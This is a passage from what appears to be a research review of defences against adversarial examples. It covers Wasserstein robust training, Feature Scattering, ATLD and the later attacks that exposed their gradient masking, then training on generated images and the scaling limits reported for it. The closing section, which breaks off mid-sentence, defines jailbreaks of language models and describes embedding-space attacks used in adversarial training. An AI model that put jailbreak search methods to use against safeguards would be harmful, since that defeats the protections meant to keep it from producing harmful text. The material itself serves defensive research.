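Searching over every distribution near the data sounds much harder than searching one ball at a time. Sinha and colleagues avoid most of the difficulty with a duality result, which replaces the budget with a price γ:

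$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]=\inf_{\gamma\ge0}\Big\{\gamma\rho+\mathbb{E}_{P_0}[\phi_\gamma(\theta;Z)]\Big\}$$

$$\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_0)=\sup_{z}\big\{\ell(\theta;z)-\gamma\,c(z,z_0)\big\}$$

Once the price is fixed, the attacker can handle each example separately, by maximising the loss minus the price of the move.

In the two-input example, let a misclassification be worth 1 to the attacker and let the cost equal the distance. The attacker gains by moving the first input if γ is below 1/2, and by moving the second if γ is below 1/4. When γ is between 1/4 and 1/2, the attacker moves only the first input, and the expression in braces equals γ + ½(1 − 2γ) = ½. This is its lowest value, and it matches the fraction of the data that the attacker could flip with an average budget of 1.

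Sinha and colleagues fix the penalty weight γ for moving examples, which determines how far the distribution can move. Their training procedure modifies each example with 15 steps of gradient ascent on the loss minus the penalty, then updates the network on the result. If the loss near an example is roughly linear with gradient *g*, and the penalty is γ times the squared distance, the best move has length ‖*g*‖/(2γ), so examples move further where the loss is steeper. Under a fixed limit on how far each example can move, an attack on a linear loss would move every example the full allowed distance.

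A high penalty for distance also makes the search reliable. The penalty curves downwards in every direction, so if it outweighs any upward curvature in the loss, the function being maximized has a single peak, which gradient ascent will find. PGD has no such guarantee. The single-peak argument requires a smooth loss, so Sinha and colleagues use a smooth activation function called ELU instead of the more common ReLU, which has a sharp corner. In their MNIST experiment, the single-peak condition held for 98% of the training examples.

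They also derive a certificate that applies to the whole population and not just to the training set. With high probability,

$$\sup_{P:\,W_c(P,P_0)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\theta;Z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\phi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)+\epsilon_n$$

The first two terms on the right can be calculated from the *n* training examples. The error term $\epsilon_n$ shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n* but grows with the complexity of the network. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that the bound may be too loose for security-critical uses, and they omit the error term when they plot the certificate. The certificate also bounds an average loss, so it doesn't show which individual inputs are safe.

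On MNIST, they compared their method with three kinds of ordinary adversarial training, limiting those methods to the perturbation size their own had reached. Every network correctly labelled at least 99% of unaltered test images. Their method made the fewest errors under PGD attacks with small limits, in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but did worse than the others at large limits. This fits the theory, because resisting larger attacks requires a lower penalty on perturbations, and the search loses its guarantee when that penalty is low.

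The method makes little use of the shape of the data. The squared distance penalizes a step along the data manifold as much as an equally long step off it, and each search involves only one example. Penalizing the two directions differently would take the manifold into account, but would require a model of it.

### Comparing features instead of pixels

Other methods compare distributions in the classifier's latent space. *Manifold Adversarial Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2018) models the last hidden layer as a mixture of Gaussians (bell-shaped clouds of points), one for each class. Its method, Manifold Adversarial Training, pulls each example's features towards the centre of its class. It then looks for the small perturbation that most changes both the network's output and the way the mixture describes the input, and trains the network to reduce that change. All the training data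 shape the clouds, but the method still perturbs each input separately.

Feature Scattering perturbs a whole batch together. *Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* proposed it as an alternative to attacks that use labels, which push examples towards the decision boundary. Each training step works as follows:

1. Pass a batch of *n* clean images through the network and record their features just before the final softmax, which turns scores into probabilities.
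2. Start a perturbed copy of each image at a random point in its epsilon-ball, and record the features of the copies.
3. Find the cheapest way to match the clean features to the perturbed ones.
4. Move every perturbed image one step in the direction that makes this cheapest matching more expensive, keeping it inside its ball.
5. Update the network on the perturbed images, using the original labels.

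The cost of the cheapest matching is an optimal transport distance, which is the Wasserstein distance applied to two finite sets:

$$\mathcal{D}=\min_{T}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n}T_{ij}\left(1-\frac{f(x_i)^{\top}f(x'_j)}{\|f(x_i)\|_2\,\|f(x'_j)\|_2}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is 0 if the features of clean image *i* and perturbed image *j* point in the same direction, and 2 if they point in opposite directions. $T_{ij}$ is the weight the matching assigns to the pair. If every image has equal weight, each row and each column of *T* adds up to 1/*n*. The Sinkhorn algorithm finds *T* approximately.

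The matching makes each perturbation depend on the rest of the batch. Suppose a batch consists of a cat and a dog, and the perturbations swap their features exactly. Each image's features are now far from those of its own original, but 𝒟 is zero because the matching with the smallest total distance pairs the perturbed cat with the clean dog and vice versa. To raise 𝒟, the perturbed features have to move away from the clean features as a group.

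This is also a concern, because the swap would make the classifier wrong on both images, but the search objective does not favor it. An attacker will often do best by giving a cat the features of a dog, which can change 𝒟 only slightly or not at all.

### How Feature Scattering scored

The table shows results on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 8/255. CW is a version of PGD that uses the gap between class scores as its loss, and the number after each attack's name is its step count. The second, third and fourth rows come from ablations, which changed one part of the method and kept its other settings the same.

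| Training perturbations | Unaltered images | One-step attack | PGD, 20 | PGD, 100 | CW, 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.7% | 54.9% | 44.9% | 44.8% | 45.4% |
| Random noise | 95.3% | 75.7% | 29.9% | 18.3% | 26.2% |
| Chosen using labels | 86.9% | 64.4% | 56.0% | 54.5% | 50.3% |
| Each image matched only to itself | 87.4% | 66.3% | 57.5% | 56.0% | 50.6% |
| Feature Scattering | 90.0% | 78.4% | 70.5% | 68.6% | 60.6% |

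Against 100 steps of PGD, Feature Scattering scored 24 points higher than adversarial training. Matching across the batch seemed important, since accuracy was about 13 points lower when the method compared each image only with its own perturbed copy.

However, the experimental settings could make a network look much more robust than it was. The network in the random-noise row correctly classified 75.7% of images under a one-step attack but only 18.3% under 100 steps of PGD. The result for perturbations chosen using labels is also surprising. Training used only one attack step, yet the network scored about 10 points higher under PGD than the one with ordinary adversarial training, which used seven.

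Label smoothing may explain part of this. The experiments used a smoothing value of 0.5, which trained the network to give the correct class a probability of only around one half and spread the rest over the other classes. This can flatten the loss around each image, leaving PGD with less useful gradients. The ablations kept the smoothing fixed, so they can't show how much it contributed.

Feature Scattering was much less accurate under AutoAttack. Qian and colleagues list it at 36.64%, compared with 44.04% for an adversarially trained network. They also list it at 44.50% under RayS, an attack that uses only the predicted label. That is 24 points lower than under 100 steps of PGD, even though RayS has less information than PGD. This is strong evidence of gradient masking.

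*Defense Against Adversarial Attacks Using Feature Scattering-based Adversarial Training* had checked for this problem by creating adversarial examples on two other networks and testing the defended network on them. The defended network was 88.7% accurate on PGD examples from an undefended network and 81.0% accurate on those from a second network trained with Feature Scattering.

Neither result is reassuring. Examples made for an undefended network usually do little harm to an adversarially trained one. In a similar test by Qian and colleagues, an ordinary adversarially trained network kept 84.40% accuracy, about 40 points more than under direct attack. And if Feature Scattering hides useful gradients, a second network trained the same way will probably hide them too, so examples made with it will also be weak. A standard adversarially trained network would have been a better source of attacks.

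### A discriminator trained on the whole dataset

Qian and colleagues argue that Feature Scattering captures only the relationships within one batch. Their method, Adversarial Training with Latent Distribution (ATLD), replaces the matching with a second network that learns from the entire dataset. The objective is

$$\min_\theta\Big\{\mathbb{E}\big[L(f_\theta(x^{adv}),y)\big]+D\big(P^*_\theta\,\|\,Q_\theta\big)\Big\}\quad\text{where}\quad P^*_\theta=\arg\max_{P_\theta}D\big(P_\theta\,\|\,Q_\theta\big)$$

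Here $Q_\theta$ is the distribution of the network's features for clean images, and $P_\theta$ is the distribution for perturbed ones. The attack perturbs each image within the usual epsilon-ball to make the two distributions as different as possible. Training then updates the network to reduce this difference and to classify the perturbed images correctly.

The measure *D* is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero for identical distributions and log 2 for distributions that don't overlap. Nobody has a formula for the distribution of a network's features, so Qian and colleagues estimate the divergence with a discriminator. This network receives a set of features *u* and outputs *V*(*u*), the probability that they came from a perturbed image. The divergence is related to the discriminator's best possible score by

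$$D(P\,\|\,Q)=\log 2+\tfrac12\max_{V}\Big\{\mathbb{E}_{u\sim P}[\log V(u)]+\mathbb{E}_{u\sim Q}[\log(1-V(u))]\Big\}$$

If the two distributions are identical, the best discriminator can only answer one half every time. The expression in braces is then −2 log 2 and the divergence is zero. If the distributions don't overlap, a perfect discriminator brings the expression to zero, which gives a divergence of log 2. (Qian and colleagues print the last term as 1 − log *V*, which would let the discriminator increase its score without limit. This is probably a misprint, and it wouldn't affect the choice of perturbations, which depends only on the first term.)

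Training is a game among three players:

- The perturbed images move to increase the discriminator's score. Each takes a single step of size ε in the direction that makes the discriminator more confident that the image is perturbed. This step doesn't use the image's label.
- The discriminator learns to tell clean features from perturbed ones. It also learns to predict the class, because the features form a separate cluster for each class and a simple clean-or-perturbed test might overlook some clusters.
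- The classifier learns to label the perturbed images correctly and to make the two sets of features indistinguishable.

The claim that this process uses global information depends on the discriminator, whose weights reflect every image in the training set. Each perturbation still comes from a separate one-step search around one image. Labels also have some influence because the discriminator learns to predict classes, although Qian and colleagues describe this part as optional.

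ATLD uses the discriminator again after training. Before classifying an input, it takes the attack step in reverse, changing the image so that the discriminator considers it less likely to be perturbed:

$$x^{t}=x-\epsilon\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\log V(f_\theta(x))\big)$$

This is meant to move the input back towards natural data and away from the decision boundary. A variant called ATLD+ halves the correction when the discriminator's output is uncertain (between 0.3 and 0.7). ATLD− has no correction.

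Qian and colleagues reported these results on CIFAR-10 at 8/255:

| Method | Unaltered images | One-step attack | PGD, 20 | PGD, 100 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 85.70% | 54.90% | 44.90% | 44.80% | 44.04% |
| Feature Scattering | 90.00% | 78.40% | 70.50% | 68.60% | 36.64% |
| ATLD | 86.42% | 84.62% | 79.48% | 74.20% | 70.49% |
| ATLD+ | 90.78% | 84.37% | 79.82% | 74.53% | 70.60% |

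The AutoAttack figure for adversarial training comes from a slightly different network, which was 87.14% accurate on unaltered images. The best competing defence in the comparison used additional training data and reached 65.88% under AutoAttack. A robust accuracy of 70.60% without such data would have been remarkable, since even in April 2026 the top entry on RobustBench, which used additional data, was only about three points higher.

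### What stronger attacks found

In *Evaluating the Adversarial Robustness of Adaptive Test-time Defenses*, Croce, Gowal and colleagues (2022) re-examined ATLD as one of nine defences that do extra optimisation when they classify an input. They used the published code and the trained networks that Qian and colleagues released.

ATLD−, the version without the correction, had scored 65.40% against 100 steps of CW. Croce and colleagues reduced its accuracy to 7.7% using APGD, the self-adjusting version of PGD in AutoAttack, with two losses. Qian and colleagues had already noted that ATLD− was vulnerable to AutoAttack and RayS, so the robustness of the full method depended on the correction.

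An attack on the full method has to find an image that is misclassified after the correction, because the correction may undo a perturbation that fools the classifier directly. According to Croce and colleagues, the original evaluation of the full defence used attacks transferred from various networks without the correction. Croce and colleagues instead attacked the whole system with APGD, changing the code only to let gradients pass through the correction step. The accuracy of ATLD+ fell to 12.6%.

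A classifier that gives every CIFAR-10 image the same label has a robust accuracy of 10%, so 12.6% is barely better than ignoring the image, and it is more than 30 points below ordinary adversarial training. The correction added about five points to the accuracy of ATLD− and made classification take four times as long.

Croce and colleagues say that Qian and colleagues reported 65.07% robust accuracy under AutoAttack, but the AutoAttack table in the ATLD paper lists 70.60% for ATLD+. In the first version of that paper, 65.07% is the accuracy of ATLD+ on CW examples created on an adversarially trained network. The discrepancy doesn't affect Croce and colleagues' own measurement, but it means the drop from the published AutoAttack result is larger than they state.

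### Signs of trouble in the original tables

In that transfer test, CW examples from an ordinary adversarially trained network reduced the accuracy of ATLD+ to 65.07%. Examples from the method's own network reduced it only to 79.77%, and a direct attack on the defence only to 79.31%. This was a warning, because an attacker with full access to a defence should do at least as well as one who attacks a different network and transfers the result. Croce and colleagues took the weak transfer from the method's own network as a sign that its gradients were misleading, so they ran their attack from 100 starting points.

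The anomaly persisted in a later version of the paper. Transferred PGD examples from an adversarially trained ResNet-18, a fairly small network, reduced the accuracy of ATLD to 76.34%, while 20 steps of PGD aimed at ATLD itself reduced it only to 79.48%.

On SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers, ATLD correctly classified 85.85% of the unaltered images but 89.07% under a one-step attack. The attack was clearly not finding the worst image in each ball, because an attack that did so couldn't raise accuracy when the attacker can always leave the image unchanged. The correction step probably caused the increase. Qian and colleagues found that it harmed results on unaltered images, and it may have done less harm to images that the attack had already moved.

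Accuracy also kept falling as the attack took more steps. On CIFAR-10, ATLD's accuracy fell from 79.48% after 20 steps of PGD to 77.06% after 40 and 74.20% after 100, so the attack was still finding new errors. Ordinary adversarial training lost only 0.1 points over the same range. Feature Scattering's drop was clearest on SVHN, from 62.9% after 20 steps to 52.0% after 100.

Changing the attack's loss also lowered Feature Scattering's score. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 46.2% against 100 steps of PGD to 30.6% against 100 steps of CW, which differs from PGD only in the loss it is designed to increase. Ordinary adversarial training scored 22.3% and 23.0% against the same two attacks.

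Qian and colleagues tried an adaptive attack that combined the classifier's loss with the discriminator's. ATLD's accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 80.4% under this attack, slightly higher than the 79.48% under ordinary PGD with the same number of steps. An attack that uses more knowledge of the defence should be at least as strong, so this result suggests that the attack was flawed and gives little evidence that the defence was robust.

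RayS, an attack that doesn't use gradients, had revealed a weakness in Feature Scattering but didn't reveal the same weakness in ATLD+. Qian and colleagues reported that ATLD+ kept an accuracy of 81.68% under RayS, higher than under their standard PGD and CW attacks.

### Why similar distributions are not enough

Qian and colleagues suggest that methods based on global information may fail against special local perturbations, which PGD misses but AutoAttack and RayS find easily. This is plausible, and the objectives of both methods help explain it.

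In ordinary adversarial training, the attack searches for perturbations that increase the same loss that training reduces. If the attack finds the true maximum and the loss there is small, then no perturbation in the ball can fool the network. Feature Scattering and ATLD lack this guarantee because their attacks increase a distance between distributions, while the network learns to classify the resulting images. A small classification loss shows only that the network can handle the perturbations this particular search produces. Other perturbations in the same ball may barely change the distance and still change the predicted label.

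Even a divergence of zero would not rule out such errors. Suppose an attacker could give every cat the features of a dog and every dog the features of a cat. If the two classes were equally common, the overall distribution of features would stay the same and no discriminator could detect the attack, but the classifier would mislabel every cat and dog. Comparing the joint distribution of features and labels would reveal the swap, because dog-like features would appear with the label "cat". ATLD's discriminator also learns to predict classes, but ATLD computes its perturbations using only the discriminator's output for whether an example is clean or perturbed.

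Distributionally robust optimisation doesn't have this weakness, because its attacker increases the classification loss directly. But it uses the distribution mainly to share one perturbation budget across examples, and its guarantees hold only for small perturbations.

The re-evaluations are therefore strong evidence against these two implementations, but weaker evidence against comparing distributions in general. Both methods took a single attack step during training and used strong label smoothing, and either choice could have caused some of the failure. Croce and colleagues say that their results do not challenge the whole idea of defences that adapt at test time, but that statement does not cover comparisons between distributions.

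A fairer test would train with the ordinary multi-step attack that uses labels, and add a penalty for differences between the distributions of clean and perturbed features. It would compare the result with training that omits the penalty but uses the same attack, network, label smoothing and amount of computation. If the penalty helped, robust accuracy should be higher under AutoAttack and under attacks designed for the new method. The ablations of Feature Scattering come closest to this design, but they relied on PGD and CW, which overestimated the robustness of the full method by more than 20 points.

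## Does training on more of the distribution help?

The simplest way to use more of the distribution is to train on many more examples, either real images or the output of a generative model. Training still runs PGD inside an epsilon-ball around each example. PGD increases the classification loss directly, so this approach avoids the weakness of Feature Scattering and ATLD. Its results have also held up much better under AutoAttack.

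### Why robustness takes more examples

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that learning a robust classifier can take far more data than learning an accurate one. In their Gaussian model, the label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

$$x = y\,\theta^{*} + \sigma z$$

Here θ* is a fixed list of *d* numbers with a typical size of 1, and *z* is random noise from a standard normal distribution. The noise level σ can be as high as a constant times *d*^(1/4). At that level, in high dimensions, a single input value is almost useless for predicting the label, although all the values together still identify it reliably.

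A linear classifier that uses *yx* from a single training example as its weights will, with high probability, have an error rate of at most 1% on unperturbed inputs. But these weights are mostly noise of size σ, and an attacker can exploit all of them. Moving every input value by ε against the sign of its weight lowers the score by roughly εσ*d*, or ε*d*^(5/4) at the highest noise level. The average score for the correct class is only *d*, so the attack succeeds once ε is well above *d*^(−1/4).

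Averaging *n* examples divides the noise in each weight by √*n*. The attack then lowers the score by about ε*d*^(5/4)/√*n*, which is less than *d* once *n* exceeds about ε²√*d*. Schmidt and colleagues prove that no learning method can do much better. For values of ε between about *d*^(−1/4) and 1/4, the number of examples needed satisfies

$$c\,\frac{\epsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}}{\log d}\;\le\; n\;\le\; c'\,\epsilon^{2}\sqrt{d}$$

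where *c* and *c*′ are constants. With fewer examples than the lower limit, the expected robust accuracy of any method is about 50%, no better than guessing. At a fixed ε, quadrupling the dimension roughly doubles the data needed for robustness, while one example remains enough for ordinary accuracy.

The size of the gap depends on the data. In a second model, every input value is either +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value to +1 or −1 needs only one, because the rounding undoes any perturbation smaller than 1. Knowing something about the structure of the data can therefore replace many examples. Schmidt and colleagues suggest that this is why robustness is easier on MNIST, where most pixels are almost fully black or white.

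Neither model resembles photographs, but adversarial training on CIFAR-10 does show signs of too little data. Schmidt and colleagues trained a network that classified the training images almost perfectly under attack. On test images, its accuracy under attack was only 47%, compared with about 87% on unaltered images.

### Real images without labels

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and labelling more is expensive. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues showed in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that additional images can improve robustness without human labels. Their method trains an ordinary classifier on the labelled images, uses it to label the new ones, and then runs adversarial training on both sets.

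This method provably works in the Gaussian model. An ordinary classifier needs few examples, and the labels it guesses only have to be right somewhat more often than wrong. About 58% accuracy is enough in the proof, because the errors shrink the average of the examples without changing its direction much. If half of the unlabelled examples contain no information about the classes, the method needs twice as many relevant examples, and so four times as many examples in total.

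The CIFAR-10 experiment added 500,000 images selected from 80 Million Tiny Images, the collection from which CIFAR-10 itself came. Accuracy under the strongest attack tried was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES without the new images. Under AutoAttack, a later attack, accuracy was 59.53%, according to the copy of the RobustBench table in *Initial Query*, a page on the researcher Nicholas Carlini's website. Ordinary training on the same enlarged dataset reached 96.4% on unaltered images and 0% under attack, so the extra images improved robustness only in combination with a local search.

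Labels add little to the benefit of extra training images on SVHN, a dataset of house-number photographs. Carmon and colleagues removed the labels from 531,000 additional images and gained 4 to 10 points of robust accuracy by training on them. Restoring the true labels added at most one more point. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) independently found that unlabelled images provide over 95% of the improvement that the same number of labelled images would.

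The new images can come from a different distribution. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Unlabeled Out-of-Domain Data* (2020) reports that adding an easily assembled set of such images substantially raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. It also describes settings where they help more than images from the original distribution.

### Images from a generator trained on the same data

In *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021) generated extra training images without using outside data. They used an existing diffusion model trained only on the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. A diffusion model turns random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. They labelled the generated images with an ordinary classifier, then used them alongside the originals in adversarial training.

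The largest network was a WideResNet-70-16, a standard image classifier with 70 layers and 16 times the basic width. Its robust accuracy was 57.14% without generated images, 63.58% with one million and 66.10% with 100 million. The same architecture had previously reached 65.87% with additional real images.

A generator can help even when it has seen only the classifier's own training set. It can't contain more information about natural images than those 50,000 images and its own design provide, but adversarial training uses that information poorly, since the network can memorise the training images together with the balls around them. A generator supplies new images between and around the originals, which makes memorising harder.

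The labels are also easy to obtain. The ordinary classifier that labelled the generated images was 95.68% accurate on the CIFAR-10 test set, so 50,000 images are enough to learn to classify natural images. Learning to keep those labels stable around new images takes more data, which the generator provides. Labels from a much worse classifier, with an accuracy of 74.47%, still raised the large network's robust accuracy to 59.83%.

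Gowal and colleagues also analyse when generated images can fully replace real ones. For a network with unlimited capacity and training, three conditions are enough:

- The labelling classifier is correct on every realistic image.
- The generator doesn't produce adversarial examples for that classifier, which would receive wrong labels.
- The generator has some chance of producing every kind of realistic image, though not necessarily in the right proportions.

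If a network has limited capacity, the third condition becomes stricter. The generated distribution must match the true one, because the network has no capacity to spare for unrealistic images.

They offer the unlimited-capacity result as an explanation for a surprising experiment. They fitted a Gaussian distribution to the pixels of each class and drew a million images from it. The images were extremely blurry, yet adding them to the training data raised the robust accuracy of a smaller network, WideResNet-28-10, by 0.93 points. The explanation is doubtful, since a million blurry samples would contain practically no realistic images. The blurry images may instead have made memorisation harder. The gain is also small, and it comes from the best of several mixing proportions. Ten training runs without generated images had a standard deviation of 0.39 points.

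Better generators helped far more. The table shows results for WideResNet-28-10 with a million images from each source. FID measures how far the overall statistics of generated images are from those of real ones, so lower is better. For the last column, Gowal and colleagues took 10,000 images each from the training set, the test set and the generator, and found each generated image's nearest neighbour. With a perfect generator, about a third of these neighbours would be other generated images.

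| Source of extra images | FID | Robust accuracy | Nearest neighbour is another generated image |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 54.44% | – |
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 55.37% | 99.65% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 55.51% | 75.89% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 55.99% | 70.22% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 58.17% | 44.65% |
| Diffusion model | 3.15 | 60.73% | 41.54% |

StyleGAN2 had a better FID than the diffusion model, but its images improved robustness less, so FID alone doesn't determine how useful generated images are. Gowal and colleagues suggest that StyleGAN2 had memorised some training images, because its images were more often closest to a training image than to a test image. The difference was less than one percentage point, so this is weak evidence of memorisation.

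Blending pairs of training images is a common way to enlarge a dataset, but it has the opposite problem from the Gaussian fit. In the same test, 90% of the blends were closest to a training image, so they added little that was new.

### Separating the images from the extra computing

The record results came from changing several things at once, including the network's size and the length of training. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) separated these effects experimentally. They used a newer diffusion model called EDM and kept the number of training steps fixed as they added images, so larger sets added variety without requiring more computation to train the classifier. The table shows AutoAttack results for WideResNet-28-10.

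| Generated images | Best point in training | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54.37% | 45.29% |
| 50,000 | 55.71% | 48.85% |
| 200,000 | 59.91% | 59.11% |
| 1 million | 63.35% | 63.50% |
| 5 million | 64.05% | 64.05% |
| 50 million | 64.53% | 64.51% |

Without generated images, robust accuracy on test images peaked early in training and then fell by nine points, while robust accuracy on training images kept rising. This pattern, called robust overfitting, almost disappeared with 500,000 generated images. Going from one million generated images to 50 million added only about one point to robust accuracy on test images.

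More generated images helped again when training lasted longer. With 20 million of them, extending training from 400 to 2,400 epochs raised robust accuracy from 63.69% to 67.31%. An epoch here means training on as many images as the original dataset contains. Without generated images, extending training from 400 to 800 epochs lowered the best result from 54.57% to 53.13%.

Adding 50 million images raises the smaller network's result from 54.37% to 64.53%. Longer training with larger batches then raises it to 67.17%, and switching to WideResNet-70-16, which has about seven times as many parameters, raises it to 70.69%. The images therefore account for about ten of the sixteen points gained, but this split depends on the order of the steps, because longer training helps only when the images have been added.

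Wang and colleagues also varied image quality by changing the number of denoising steps in EDM. With a million images each time, robust accuracy rose from 57.78% at an FID of 35.5 to 62.81% at 2.5 and 63.35% at 1.8. With a million EDM images and 400 epochs, they matched the result Gowal and colleagues had achieved on the same architecture with 100 million images and 2,000 epochs. Some of that efficiency may come from selection, since Wang and colleagues generated five million images and kept the 20% that an ordinary classifier scored highest.

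### How far scaling can go

Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, trained hundreds of networks to predict the effect of adding parameters, images and image quality. One of their formulas for the test loss, which combines errors on unaltered and attacked images, is

$$L = \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B'}{D^{\beta}} + E'$$

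Here *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of training images. The first two terms shrink as the network and the dataset grow, but *E*′ does not. Both *B*′ and *E*′ depend on the FID of the generated images, so better images lower *E*′ and make each additional image more useful. The other symbols are constants fitted to the results.

With good images, the most efficient use of additional computing is to enlarge the network and the dataset at about the same rate. With images of FID 35.5, most of it should go into a larger network, because more poor images add little. According to the formulas, the record network of Wang and colleagues was too large for its training budget. Bartoldson and colleagues confirmed this by using the same amount of computing to train a network less than a third of its size on more images. The smaller network's robust accuracy was 71.59%, about a point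 higher than the record network's.

Their best network, a WideResNet-94-16, reached 73.71%. It trained on 500 million samples, drawn from 300 million different generated images and the original dataset. Another network trained only on generated images and reached 71.7%, more than Wang and colleagues had achieved with a mixture of generated and original images, so the classifier hardly needs the original images once a generator has learned from them.

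Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that robust accuracy would reach only about 90% even with unlimited, perfect generated images. Training a network to that level would take around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 high-end processors. Training their best network took a little over 10²¹ operations.

This is a long extrapolation from networks that score below 75%. The formula also has a built-in floor, so fitting it to the data determines only the floor's height. All the networks were WideResNets trained with TRADES, and another architecture or training method could have a different floor.

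To see whether a limit near 90% was plausible, three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 test images on which AutoAttack had made their best network fail. They labelled about 64% correctly. If people labelled all the other test images correctly, human accuracy would be 90.46%. The close match with the predicted limit may be partly a coincidence, since one figure comes from extrapolating a curve and the other from three people labelling one network's failures. The attack also targeted the network, not people, so 90.46% does not measure human robust accuracy.

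The exercise casts doubt on the assumption that a change of 8/255 leaves the true label intact. Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images invalid because people could not reliably recognise the original class. In 39% of those, the attack had produced what looked like a clear picture of another class, and most of the people gave the same wrong answer as the network. Attacks on robust networks probably produce more such images, since fooling these networks requires more meaningful changes to the picture. Removing the invalid images raises the network's accuracy to 79.49% and the human estimate to 96.46%, which still leaves a gap of 17 points.

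### The leading results in 2026

The table shows the main steps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. The parameter counts are approximate.

| Source | Network | Parameters | Extra images | Unaltered images | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline in Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | None | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| Carmon and colleagues | WideResNet-28-10 | 36 million | 500,000 real | 89.69% | 59.53% |
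| Gowal and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 100 million generated | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| Wang and colleagues | WideResNet-70-16 | 267 million | 50 million generated | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues | WideResNet-94-16 | 365 million | 300 million generated | 93.68% | 73.71% |

Training on additional images improved ordinary accuracy as well as robustness, but robust models still label unaltered images less accurately than ordinary classifiers do. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared the models on RobustBench with ordinary classifiers, the best of which labels 99.5% of unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly.

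Bunzel's July 2026 comparison ranks a different CIFAR-10 entry first, with 75.28% accuracy under AutoAttack. This entry applies the method from *MeanSparse* (2024) to a WideResNet-94-16, almost certainly the one Bartoldson and colleagues trained. The method modifies an adversarially trained network so that it replaces any internal value close to its training-set average with that average. This requires no additional images.

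Small changes to such a value then don't affect the output, so part of the 1.6-point gain could be gradient masking. RobustBench lowers a network's listed robust accuracy when a stronger attack reduces it, which may be why the unmodified network still topped its leaderboard in April 2026.

On ImageNet, where the usual limit is 4/255, the top entry in Bunzel's comparison also uses MeanSparse and scores 62.12%. According to the leaderboard's labels, 29 of the 30 ImageNet models use no additional training data. But those labels seem to count only outside images, since the table doesn't mark a network that Gowal and colleagues trained with 100 million generated images.

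Generated images at first helped little on ImageNet, where Gowal and colleagues gained only 0.86 points, perhaps because it already has over a million training images. In *Scaling and Taming Adversarial Training with Synthetic Data*, Wu, Huang and colleagues (2025) scaled up both the generated data and the network, and controlled an instability in the loss that had led to overfitting. They report 71.54% accuracy under AutoAttack. If they used the same perturbation limit as the leaderboard, this is nine points above its best entry, though the newest model listed there dates from 2024.

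### Manifold structure or only more data?

There is a good case that these methods merely use more data. They search around each image just as ordinary adversarial training does, and the classifier never learns which directions lead off the manifold. Unlabelled real images work about as well as generated ones, images from other distributions also help, and even blurry Gaussian samples may help slightly. Much of the benefit comes from preventing memorisation, which doesn't require an accurate model of natural images.

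The quality of the generated images matters as well as their number. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, improving the quality of a million images raised robust accuracy by more than five points, while increasing their number from one million to fifty million added about one point. For its images to be this useful, the generator has to capture the shape of the distribution. It learns that shape from the same 50,000 images that the classifier has, so what it adds must come from its design and training, which suit the structure of natural images.

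*Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) provides some further support for this second reading. It adds a training signal that aligns the classifier's internal representations with those of a diffusion model, and reports consistent improvements across datasets. Diffusion models therefore seem to contain useful information that a classifier doesn't get from training on their images alone. But this information need not describe the manifold. Copying the diffusion model's representations might help because they are partly robust.

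These methods are probably better described as using a model of the manifold to decide where to search, but not how. Most of the improvement must come from how the network generalises beyond the balls, rather than from filling the epsilon-tube with them. If the manifold has 20 dimensions, going from 50,000 to 300 million images reduces the typical distance between neighbouring images by only about a third.

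The resulting classifiers still accept many inputs that are not natural images. *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* estimates that the inputs an ordinary network confidently assigns to a CIFAR-10 class vary in about 3,060 of the 3,072 possible dimensions. The estimate falls to about 250 for the most robust networks, which is still far above the figure for natural images.

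## Does the idea carry over to language models?

An image classifier is robust if small changes to a picture don't change its answer. Researchers usually call a language model robust if it doesn't produce harmful text, whatever prompt it receives. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets a model to comply with a harmful request it would normally refuse. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) therefore treats prompts mainly as triggers for bad responses, not as inputs whose meaning an attack must preserve.

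Under this definition, changes to a prompt don't have to stay small the way changes to an image do, because a harmful response is harmful however strange the prompt. But a model could meet the definition by refusing everything, so researchers also have to test each defence on harmless requests.

### Searching around one prompt

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each one into a list of numbers called its embedding. Because tokens are discrete, an attack can't follow the gradient in small steps, so searching for a damaging prompt in text is slow. *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks* (Xhonneux and Günnemann, 2024) perturbed the embeddings instead. This took orders of magnitude less computation, and the resulting robustness carried over to attacks made of real text.

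Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write the search as

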